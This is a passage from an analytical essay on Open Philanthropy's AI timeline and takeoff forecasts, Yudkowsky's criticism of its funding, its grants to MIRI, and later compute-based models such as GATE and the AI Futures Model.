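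Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one takes the earlier premises into account, and Carlsmith set his up that way. The method can also exaggerate danger. Someone who lists six things that must go right for humanity to survive, and gives each an 80% chance, will conclude that there is a 74% chance of disaster. Showing that 5% is too low therefore requires an argument about particular premises, beyond the general objection.

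Modest changes to the individual probabilities can greatly change Carlsmith's estimate. Raising the first five by 10 to 20 percentage points each, to 80%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60%, increases the product from 5% to about 20%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate, adding a note in May 2022 that it was now above 10%.

### Who believed what

Insiders largely confirmed Yudkowsky's description of what Open Philanthropy believed around 2020. In a reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a former researcher at CHAI, an AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, described the organisation's views at that time. The researcher thought that if it could be said to have a view, it was a median timeline of about 30 years and a risk of ruin of about 10%.

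The person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 also replied. In late 2021 they thought transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and at least a 10% chance by 2036. The 2060 estimate supports Yudkowsky's memory of leaders who expected AI later than Cotra did. By 2025 the same person thought AI would more likely than not arrive by about 2031, and granted that the older timelines might count as bad.

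Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford is weaker. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that in 2017 he had asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing when they expected AGI. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so five of the eight fell within 17 years of the exercise. Ord's records from the time are better evidence than anyone's memory, but they only address Yudkowsky's claim about dates. In his book *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10%, within the range that Yudkowsky criticised. The people in Ord's exercise also worked at a research institute, so their views are weak evidence about who controlled Open Philanthropy's money.

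Some of Open Philanthropy's advisers may have expected AI sooner than its publications suggested. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered that close advisers to its staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017. Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 hosted by people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and rush to build it without hearing that it was dangerous. The commenter withheld the names and details, so nobody can check the story. If it is accurate, it reflects well on what Open Philanthropy's advisers believed but poorly on their unwillingness to say it in public.

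Both of Yudkowsky's numbers were out of date before ChatGPT came out. Carlsmith had doubled his estimate by May 2022, and Cotra moved her median to about 2040 that August. An engineer who worked on Davidson's takeoff model wrote that its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release. The charge therefore fits 2020 and 2021 better than 2022. Yudkowsky could answer that he asked about control of funding, and a researcher's revised estimate doesn't show that funding changed.

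### The decision of 2016

The clearest written link between a forecast and Open Philanthropy's priorities dates from May 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his 10% estimate was important to his stance. Without it, he would not have given AI such a high priority, though it would probably still have been one of the organisation's focus areas. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would also produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%.

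Karnofsky's reasons had little in common with Cotra's later method. He looked at a survey in which leading AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. Their median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He distrusted the survey because he suspected that people had answered without much thought. He also thought that attempts to predict when computers would match the brain's processing power had very limited relevance to forecasting what AI could do. He relied mainly on long conversations with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers who were close friends of his. He acknowledged that they weren't a representative sample.

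At first, the decision mostly affected how staff spent their time. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy was placing a larger "bet" on AI that year than on its other focus areas, though not necessarily spending more money on it.

Cotra's report gave Open Philanthropy no reason to reverse this decision, which rested on a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Her median was 2050, but her model gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, so its figure for 2036 was higher than Karnofsky's minimum. Open Philanthropy also wanted her research to help it divide its budget among worldviews, and a later date might have reduced AI's share. The replies to Yudkowsky don't settle whether it did, because they are about spending within AI safety.

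### Four grants to MIRI

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, is a good test case because Open Philanthropy published its reasons for funding it. Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI four general support grants totaling $14.6 million.

| Year | Amount | Period | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Strong doubts about the research, but credit for MIRI's early work and for its unusual approach |
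| 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | An excellent review of one result, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years | Similar pros and cons, with the amount set by a committee |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | 2 years | The same |

The first grant to MIRI followed an unusually long review. MIRI picked five recent results from its "Agent Foundations" research, mathematical work on questions such as how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty about logic. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, and eight outside academics assessed the work. One Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years,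 but decided on a single grant of $500,000.

One reason did depend on when AI would arrive. The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. This counts against Yudkowsky's account, because a funder more convinced that deep learning would soon produce such AI would have had less reason to support MIRI's main programme.

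Open Philanthropy disagreed with MIRI about the danger but listed MIRI's outlook among the benefits of the grant. MIRI gave an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents and was pessimistic about finding general safety measures, and Open Philanthropy wanted some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail. Open Philanthropy's main reservations were about the value of the research and MIRI's lack of experience with machine learning. It also thought MIRI communicated undiplomatically, which had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk.

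Reputation affected the size of the grant too. Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have justified anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the figure that best signalled its attitude. One participant in the 2025 discussion was right about the signalling but misremembered the range as $500,000 to $1.5 million, which would make the grant the lowest option. Mistakes like this are why recollections from a decade later deserve less weight than a document from the time.

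Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI after only a year. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes this largely to one outstanding machine-learning researcher, who was very positive about MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical given its advisers' views as a group, but it now saw a better case that the research might prove extremely valuable, and it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

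A committee set the next two amounts by combining its members' judgements, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and its explanation of the 2020 grant. Neither explanation includes the members' reasoning, so a forecast could have influenced the amounts without being mentioned. The amounts went up. MIRI (2020) described the 2020 grant as the largest MIRI had received to date. MIRI expected that grant and the remaining money from the 2019 grant to cover roughly 60% of its budget over two years. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was to come from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but MIRI later added that Open Philanthropy had decided not to go ahead with the partnership with Delo.

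These four grants are limited evidence about the charge because neither report could have determined them. MIRI announced the last one in April 2020, before Cotra had released her draft and a year before Carlsmith's report. Staff may already have held similar views, however. If Yudkowsky's conversation with Open Philanthropy took place later, it was about money that MIRI might get in future, and we can't tell from these grants whether what he heard was true.

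The grants also have some bearing on the takeoff dispute. By 2016, Open Philanthropy and its advisers already had an intuition that safety research is most promising when it stays close to cutting-edge machine learning. That makes the most sense if dangerous AI will resemble earlier systems, as gradualists tend to expect. Open Philanthropy published its report on takeoff speed seven years later, so the takeoff model can't have caused this preference.

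### Betting on an early date

Several people who knew the grantmaking argued that Open Philanthropy's median forecast mattered less than Yudkowsky supposed. The former CHAI researcher wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that funders of technical research almost always want to act as if AI will come sooner and be more dangerous than they expect, because those worlds are easier to influence. Another commenter had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at such worlds. This commenter thought staff would have made very different grants if they had simply done whatever was best on the assumption that AI was over 30 years away and the risk was below 10%.

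Money for safety research probably does more good if AI arrives early, because few people will have worked on the problem by then and each additional researcher will make more difference. If AI arrives in 2060, later funders will have decades to help, and they will know much more about the systems. Similarly, safety research only changes the outcome if AI would otherwise be dangerous, so a funder can assume that it would be when choosing projects.

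Suppose a foundation thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will arrive early and an 85% chance that it will arrive late. It also thinks that a dollar spent now does five times as much good if AI arrives early. It can weight each possibility by multiplying the probability by the value of a dollar:

- Early: 0.15 × 5 = 0.75
- Late: 0.85 × 1 = 0.85

If the foundation divides its budget in proportion to these weights, preparing for early AI gets 0.75 ÷ 1.60, or 47% of the money. An outsider who saw only the foundation's forecast might have guessed 15%.

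Dividing the money this way is best if returns diminish so that each doubling of spending on one possibility adds the same benefit. If returns didn't diminish at all, the foundation should put everything into preparing for late AI, since 0.85 is greater than 0.75. In practice returns do diminish, because the best projects run out.

The next table repeats the calculation for other forecasts.

| Chance of early AI | Budget share if money is equally useful either way | Budget share if money does five times as much good when AI is early |
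|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 7.5% | 29% |
| 15% | 15% | 47% |
| 30% | 30% | 68% |
| 80% | 80% | 95% |

By this argument, a funder with a median forecast of 30 years needn't neglect earlier dates, but the forecast still matters. If the foundation in the example halves its probability of early AI from 15% to 7.5%, the share of its budget spent on early AI falls from 47% to 29%. Someone who thinks early AI is 80% likely would spend about twice the original share.

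The argument also works less well for forecasts of danger than for forecasts of dates. A funder who follows it spends money on scenarios where the outcome is still open. If that funder puts the risk at 10%, they will probably imagine that good technical research has a fair chance of solving the problem in the dangerous scenarios. Yudkowsky thinks the problem is so hard that research along current lines will almost certainly fail. If he is right, the best use of the money may be to persuade governments to stop AI development, and a funder who merely assumes that AI is dangerous won't necessarily reach that conclusion.

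The evidence that Open Philanthropy reasoned this way comes mostly from memory. The commenter who said most of the money was aimed at earlier and more dangerous AI wasn't sure how to measure this. On timing, the commenter cited Karnofsky's 2016 post, which shows that a less-than-even chance of early AI shaped the organisation's priorities. The commenter believed the same was true of danger but offered no evidence.

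The former head of the AI risk work recalled spending significant time between 2016 and 2022 asking what Open Philanthropy should do if AI were ten, five or three years away, and whether it was already funding the best options in each case. A 10% to 50% chance that AI would arrive by 2036 seemed to them like plenty of reason for urgent action. It also seemed like a bold bet when most people acted as if AI were nowhere near.

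### Where the date could still matter

The former head also objected to judging decisions by the accuracy of forecasts. A trader can make good decisions about whether to buy a share and how to limit the risk without working out a precise probability for every future price. Similarly, a funder can look for grants that would be useful across a wide range of possible arrival dates for AI. Much of Open Philanthropy's AI spending fits that description. By 2024 most of it was going to basic research and to training people, and a better-trained field is useful whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

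Other choices do depend on the forecast date. The former head recalled that many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy work. Even in hindsight, the former head thought that following their advice would have been a mistake. Later events partly support that judgement, because policy work takes years to build up and governments became interested in AI quite suddenly after ChatGPT. However, the former head was assessing their own decisions.

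The pace of spending is another such choice. A foundation that wants to spend a fixed sum before AI arrives would spend a tenth of it each year if it expected AI in ten years, but only a thirtieth if it expected AI in thirty. According to the former head, some people with short timelines wanted Open Philanthropy to fund almost anything that could plausibly use the money. The former head would reject that approach even if AGI were a year away, presumably because a short deadline doesn't make weak projects good. Still, Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, after expectations about AI had changed. Part of the increase must be because the field had grown and had more projects worth funding. But some of those projects might have existed earlier if Open Philanthropy had expected AI sooner and tried harder to create them.

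The defence may be weakest on public communication. The former CHAI researcher did not know whether Open Philanthropy was willing to fund efforts to convince the public that AI was coming soon or was very dangerous, and didn't recall many such projects ready for funding in 2020. A funder that considers a possibility unlikely can still pay for research into it, but would find it much harder to pay for a campaign telling everyone it is the most likely outcome.

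### What kind of work does hedged money buy?

After hearing that Open Philanthropy had targeted its funding at the possibility that AI would arrive early and be dangerous, Yudkowsky disputed the value of the resulting work. He argued that when a funder tells researchers that AI is probably many years off and won't kill everyone, but asks for some papers just in case, the papers it gets tend to do more harm than good. The commenter he was answering asked whether the facts about targeting had ever mattered. That complaint is reasonable, since Yudkowsky had originally asked whether views like his had ever directed substantial funding.

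His new argument is still serious because it challenges the weakest part of the leverage calculation. The foundation in the example gives 47% of its budget to early AI because it assumes each dollar does five times as much good there. If the researchers it pays don't really believe in early AI, or play down how bad things could get, the money might achieve nothing.

Another commenter asked why the attitude of grant officials would spoil the work of sincere researchers. Yudkowsky suggested that funders choose people whose views seem reasonable to them, and that researchers know who pays their salaries. He had no estimate of how much each contributed. As an example, he cited a group of hired forecasters who he thought had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. He didn't name a safety paper that had suffered in this way.

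While at CHAI, the researcher once asked someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed on some question. The person refused to answer because they didn't want grantees to adapt to the funder's beliefs, which the researcher found frustrating at the time. This refusal is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling him which premises to address. The two accounts may both be accurate, since different employees could have behaved differently and the conversations may have been years apart. The researcher also accepted that grantees might have conformed anyway, and said that some communities deferred a great deal to Open Philanthropy's views, more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money.

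The grants to MIRI are also some evidence against Yudkowsky's explanation. Open Philanthropy funded about half of MIRI's budget even though it doubted MIRI's approach and didn't share its pessimism, and it gave that disagreement as one of its reasons for the funding. But MIRI was already well established and had other donors, so it could ignore its largest funder's views more easily than a graduate student applying for a first grant could.

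Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, raised the question of motive in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He thought Yudkowsky had overstated the differences in belief but was right about their direction. He had seen the reports as sincere attempts to work out the truth and make the reasoning public, and thought it only a secondary problem that their authors worked for a big funder. Yudkowsky agreed that the authors were sincere, but thought they had failed to notice how hard it is to keep beliefs about AI from shifting towards whatever suits one's funders and friends.

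If that drift also affected grantees, it would be hard to detect from the published grants. Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of the proposals it came across, and its grants database lists only the ones it accepted. Researchers who toned down a proposal before submitting it, or who assumed they had no chance and never applied, don't appear there.

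## Which other organisations took up the models?

Open Philanthropy's models spread most clearly through Epoch AI, which the organisation funds, and through the later jobs of the people who wrote them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also traces its model to Cotra and Davidson. All of these successors kept effective compute as their measure of progress, but most replaced Open Philanthropy's numbers for it.

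### Epoch AI's funding

Open Philanthropy first funded Epoch AI in June 2022, with $1.96 million for research on trends in machine learning and on forecasting transformative AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. In February 2023, it added $188,558 for "worldview investigations". Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, up to October 2026. They total $47.8 million, including $22.7 million from the latest grant. The other donations listed with amounts total about $2.2 million, though Epoch also earns money from contracts with AI companies and governments.

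Epoch also worked directly on Davidson's report, writing the code for the Full Takeoff Model and running the experiments (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). It then built a website where anyone could change the model's inputs. By January 2026, Davidson and Cotra held two of the four seats on Epoch's board (Epoch AI, 2026).

Epoch's research now informs its funder's decisions. In the same report, Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance and policy work at Coefficient Giving, called timelines a key crux for its AI grantmaking strategy. He said that an updated timelines analysis had often taken its parameter values from Epoch. His remark is recent, so it isn't evidence of what drove grants before ChatGPT.

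Epoch's researchers found that algorithmic progress was much faster than Cotra had assumed, so on this point they did not just repeat the assumptions of Open Philanthropy, which funded their work. But they still measured progress in Cotra's terms, so their finding doesn't test whether those terms are the right ones to use.

### What GATE kept and changed

In March 2025 Epoch published GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), its own model of AI and the economy. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), credits Davidson with inspiring its treatment of automation and adopts his FLOP gap. Its central estimate of the effective compute needed to automate every task, 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, comes from Cotra.

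GATE uses a simple curve to convert compute into automation. AI can do 10% of tasks until effective compute reaches a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks until none are left. Under the default settings, full automation takes a little under six orders of magnitude beyond the threshold, so each order automates roughly another 15% of tasks. Davidson's best guess was a steeper curve, with the last 80% of tasks spread over four orders.

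GATE's biggest change is to investment, whose growth Davidson had taken as given. In GATE, a "social planner" divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximise households' long-run benefit. The planner invests heavily in AI before it earns much, because automation will bring returns later. Expanding chip production too quickly raises its cost, which limits how much the planner can expand it at once. GATE also accounts for the fact that better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new ones.

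*GATE* (2025), the post that launched Epoch AI's model, reports results in which the model's planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Economic growth rises to between two and twenty times its recent average of about 3%. Epoch called the spending figure unrealistic and recommended using the model to study general patterns. It also says in the model's documentation that the outputs depend on the chosen assumptions and aren't its own forecasts.

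GATE shares Davidson's assumption that automation rises continuously with effective compute, but users can replace the default curve with any other, including one that jumps. That would still leave out part of Yudkowsky's worry, because the model's planner normally has perfect foresight and would anticipate the jump. An optional setting makes investors uncertain and lets them learn from events.

The paper also acknowledges the outside reviewer's objection to Davidson's report, that effective compute ignores how an algorithm's value can change with the size of the training run.

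Epoch published two reviews of GATE. The economist Ben Golub called it an impressive achievement and expected its treatment of technology to become a benchmark for economists. His main criticism was that GATE holds constant how well AI and human labour can substitute for each other. An AI that starts by doing routine work for experts might later manage or replace them, which could change the model's predictions. He also wanted Epoch to study taxes, subsidies and the harms that companies ignore. The basic model has a single planner, so it can't represent cases where a company's interests differ from everyone else's.

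Ryan Greenblatt raised a more basic objection in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, writing that GATE made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. In GATE, training is valuable mainly because it increases the share of human tasks that AI can do, so spending on training stops once AI can do them all. A real developer would probably still want AI that could do things people can't. Greenblatt also found GATE's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median scenario. He had spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, but his criticism about superhuman performance follows from how the model works, and it means GATE is of limited use for studying what happens after full automation.

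### Davidson's work on software alone

Davidson's newer models start close to where GATE stops. After Open Philanthropy, he worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute and then became a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation, according to Faster, Please!'s *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*. There he has mainly studied the software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms and data faster and faster without needing more chips.

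Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that the feedback from AI systems improving AI research could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then estimated the size of the effect. They imagined a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This increases the thinking devoted to research 900-fold, while the supply of chips stays the same.

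Their model depends heavily on two numbers. The first, *r*, is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The second, *p*, is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. Each time software doubles, the company in effect gets twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the pace by 2ᵖ. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2 to the power of *p*/*r*. The net effect of each doubling is therefore:

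New pace = old pace × 2 to the power of *p*(1 − 1/*r*)

The table uses their median value for *p*, which is 0.3.

| Value of *r* | Change in pace after each doubling of software |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (their lower bound) | 27% slower |
| 1.2 (their median) | 4% faster |
| 3.6 (their upper bound) | 16% faster |

In the median case, ten doublings would make progress only about 40% faster, even ignoring the limits of software. Most of the explosion comes from the initial jump in research labour, which they estimated would make software progress about eight times faster. They attributed half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so eight years of software progress in one year would equal about four years of overall progress.

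Davidson and Houlden's simulations gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years. They described this as falling between the views of sceptics and those of people who expect extremely rapid, sustained gains. Someone who defines a sudden takeoff by calendar time might well count ten years of progress in one year as sudden. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one author accepted that a wider range of uncertainty would be fair, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

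The newer model mostly covers in more detail a period that Davidson's 2023 report treated briefly, and it doesn't replace his forecast of a three-year takeoff. In 2023 Davidson already expected superintelligence within about a year of AGI, and he put the returns to software research at 1.25, close to the new median for *r*.

Davidson and Houlden estimated how much further software could improve, using the same figure for a human lifetime of learning, 10²⁴ FLOP, that Cotra had used to forecast when AI would arrive. They assumed that training the first AI to automate AI research would take 10²⁸ FLOP, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient than a person at learning. After allowing for uncertainty, and for algorithms and data better than the brain's, they estimated that software could improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, a range they stressed was especially speculative.

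*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops in which AI could improve AI software, design better chips and eventually run the factories that make them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which Davidson co-wrote, focuses on software because companies can use improved AI for further research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years. It calls on governments to treat preparing for an intelligence explosion as an urgent priority.

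### Cotra's present views

Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can carry out long tasks alone. She gave her recent views to 80,000 Hours while she was still a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, where she had led grantmaking for technical AI safety in 2024. She thought AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely by the early 2030s. She forecast a different milestone in 2020, but she clearly expects very powerful AI much sooner than she did then.

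Her view of takeoff has changed less. She expects weaker and narrower systems to change the world considerably before AI surpasses all experts. After that, it might take only a year or two for AI to control enough robots and factories to produce more AI without human labour. She contrasted this with the view that somebody will unexpectedly find the key to extreme superintelligence. She also recommended Davidson's work on the three feedback loops.

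### The AI Futures Project replaces the brain

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the next few years of AI development, in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes its AI systems by their training compute. Agent-0, for example, takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 50 times the story's figure for GPT-4. The writers didn't all expect events to move as quickly as they do in the story. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

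AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, describes its predecessors as a line of forecasts running from Moravec to Cotra, then to the Full Takeoff Model and GATE. It credits Cotra with shifting attention to the compute needed to train a mind, and the two later models with adding AI's contribution to research. The project says its model follows them in tracking the growth of training compute, although most of the progress in its simulations comes from software.

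The project stopped using the brain to estimate how much compute AGI requires because, by 2025, it thought that trends in test results provided better evidence. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the AI completes successfully half the time. The project extrapolates this trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff. The model also lets the time horizon grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

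This change removes Cotra's most speculative step but adds another, because someone still has to decide what time horizon an automated coder would need. Success on measured tasks also might not carry over to real jobs. But the AI Futures Project can check its curve every few months, whereas Cotra had no existing system close to human ability to check her estimates against.

The AI Futures Project also modeled takeoff differently from Davidson and Houlden, who inferred its pace from past gains in software efficiency. The project concentrates on "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. If AI's taste improves quickly enough to compensate for ideas getting harder to find, each advance takes less time than the last. Otherwise the acceleration can die out until developers get more chips. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that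 superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and 60% within three years. His results from the model were 26% and 43%, but the model leaves out hardware research and automation in the wider economy.

The new model no longer uses Cotra's anchors, but one of its inputs comes from Epoch AI, which Coefficient Giving funds. Lifland told Epoch that the project had used Epoch's index of AI capabilities to estimate the recent rate of software progress.

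The project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported slightly shorter timelines. In November 2026 the project published *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

### Safety tests at AI companies

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which *GATE* cites as an example of industry use, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published later that year, called for tests after every doubling. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

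These schedules depend on a weak version of the continuity assumption. Anthropic had to assume that a model would rarely become drastically more dangerous within a fourfold increase, but not that the whole path to AGI would be smooth. If Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude is right, Anthropic's rule would require six or seven rounds of tests during takeoff. But if a new method brought most of the gain in one step, that step could fall between two tests.

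There is no good evidence that Anthropic got this measure from Cotra or Davidson. A closer source was research on scaling laws, which found that language models improve predictably as training compute grows. Jared Kaplan, who led an influential 2020 study of these laws, co-founded Anthropic with several of his co-authors. Another founder, Tom Brown, had co-written the study of algorithmic efficiency that Cotra relied on. Dario Amodei had also advised Cotra, so any influence could have gone from the future founders to Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith did not leave Open Philanthropy for Anthropic until 2025, two years after the policy appeared.

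Anthropic's 2024 revision kept the fourfold threshold and added a second trigger, six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods, which covers gains that a measure of training compute might miss. By 2026 the company was also publishing general risk reports, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites one from February and one from August.

If AI speeds up research, models tested on a calendar schedule would improve more between tests. Davidson and Houlden estimated that effective compute had recently grown about tenfold a year, which means it roughly triples in six months. If three years of progress happened in one year, it would grow about 30-fold in six months. A rule based on effective compute would require more frequent tests as progress accelerated, provided that the company could still measure effective compute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026)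 cites a piece by Davidson on how companies' scaling policies could include the risk of AI accelerating its own development.

### The unit, the assumption and the forecast

| Successor | Stated source | What it kept | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Cotra and Davidson | Effective compute, the FLOP gap and Cotra's training requirement | Fixed growth rates for investment |
| Davidson and Houlden's model | Davidson's earlier work | Effective compute and diminishing returns to research | The brain as a guide to the date |
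| AI Futures Model | Cotra, Davidson and GATE | Effective compute and AI's contribution to research | The brain as a guide to training requirements |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | None established | Effective compute as a trigger for tests | Not applicable |

The unit of measurement, effective compute, spread furthest, but it is also the hardest part to credit to Open Philanthropy. *GATE* cites scaling-law research as a main reason for using it, and AI companies could have adopted it even if Cotra had never written her report.

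Organisations that took up the models usually kept the assumption that progress would be continuous. Later models mostly projected faster progress, and they covered in more detail what happens after AI takes over its own research, the part of the process that most interested Yudkowsky.

The forecast has lasted less well than the rest of the models. GATE kept Cotra's training requirement, but according to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. Cotra no longer holds her 2020 view. The clearest borrowing from Open Philanthropy is Davidson's way of connecting compute to the economy, through the FLOP gap and the feedback from automated research.

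## Did the reports crowd out belief in sudden takeoff?

There is little evidence that the reports crowded out belief in sudden takeoff. Most critics who accuse Open Philanthropy of distorting beliefs about AI focus on when it will arrive or how dangerous it will be, and few mention takeoff speed. Some people did move towards gradualism, but good arguments could have persuaded them. Crowding out would mean that people who would otherwise have defended sudden takeoff dropped the view, kept quiet or found no audience because of Open Philanthropy's money or standing.

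### Who has said this about takeoff speed?

Yudkowsky himself complained that Open Philanthropy overestimated how long AI would take to arrive and underestimated its danger. The philosopher David Thorstad and the forum commenter Zach Stein-Perlman worried about groupthink and deference around Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, but neither claimed that the organisation had driven out belief in sudden takeoff.

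*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s could reasonably have been very confident in a fast takeoff, because the case for it had significant gaps. It cites as part of its evidence that a number of people became much more sympathetic to slow takeoff once others published arguments for it. It doesn't claim that a consensus against fast takeoff exists. It describes people being persuaded, and much of that persuasion came before the reports. Hanson made his case in 2008, and Christiano published his essay two years before Cotra's draft.

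People also deferred to Yudkowsky. The former CHAI researcher wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that the rationalists, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, defer to him much as others deferred to Open Philanthropy. The researcher thought both groups underestimate how much they defer. If so, deference may once have made belief in sudden takeoff more common than the arguments for it justified, and some of the later decline in that belief could be a correction.

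### Pleasing the funder

Yudkowsky thought that grantees tell a funder what it wants to hear and that funders choose people who already sound reasonable to them. Grantees can only tailor their views this way if they know what the funder believes. The staff member who refused to tell a CHAI researcher their opinion was trying to prevent this, but anyone could read Cotra's numbers once her draft came out in 2020, and Carlsmith's from 2021. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) told entrants in the contest rules that the organisation's published work on AI broadly represented the judges' views. That makes the later statement that Open Philanthropy had no institutional view less reassuring.

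An applicant who wanted to please Open Philanthropy had less guidance on takeoff speed. The organisation published no report on it until 2023, and Cotra's model is compatible with a sudden jump. But the applicant might have noticed that Open Philanthropy preferred safety research close to current machine learning, and adjusted a proposal to match. A researcher could spend years on projects that only make sense if progress is gradual, without anyone asking what they thought about takeoff. Funding could plausibly have favoured gradualism in this way even without the reports.

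### Deference to a long report

Few people have time to check a long report, so it can carry more authority than it deserves. Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* that Cotra's supposedly informal report was 169 pages long and would probably affect millions of dollars in funding. He also described a small cottage industry of people summarising it. Many readers must have learned her forecast date from a summary without opening the spreadsheet.

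Daniel Kokotajlo recalled in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each number to the one he thought was right, and got a median of about 2030, twenty years earlier than hers. He still deferred to her framework. He called her report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, compared it to a climate model, and said everyone should base their forecasts on variations of it.

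Yudkowsky argued that if the same model can produce a forecast of either 2030 or 2050, people must be starting from an intuition and then looking for numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure which came first. Yudkowsky's point also weakens the charge that the reports crowded out belief in sudden takeoff. If people choose their date first and the settings afterwards, the model can't have done much to change the minds of those who used it, though it could still have influenced people who saw only the headline.

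The framework may also have subtly drawn attention away from sudden takeoff. Someone who uses Cotra's spreadsheet thinks about chip prices, budgets and the efficiency of algorithms, all of which she projected as smooth trends. Kokotajlo argued that the framework assumes very little, because a user who thinks data is the real obstacle can enter a different trend. A user could also enter a sudden breakthrough, but people usually think hardest about a model's standard inputs, and the chance of a jump isn't one of Cotra's.

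### MIRI's reputation

Open Philanthropy's prestige could also have made MIRI look like a fringe group. One participant in the discussion repeated a rumour that when Open Philanthropy's staff interviewed academics about funding AI research, the academics dismissed MIRI as cranks, and the staff then feared that an association with MIRI would damage their own credibility. This fits the first MIRI grant, whose size Open Philanthropy chose partly as a signal. But if the rumour is true, academics already looked down on MIRI before the forecasting reports existed, though Open Philanthropy may have made that reputation worse by keeping its distance.

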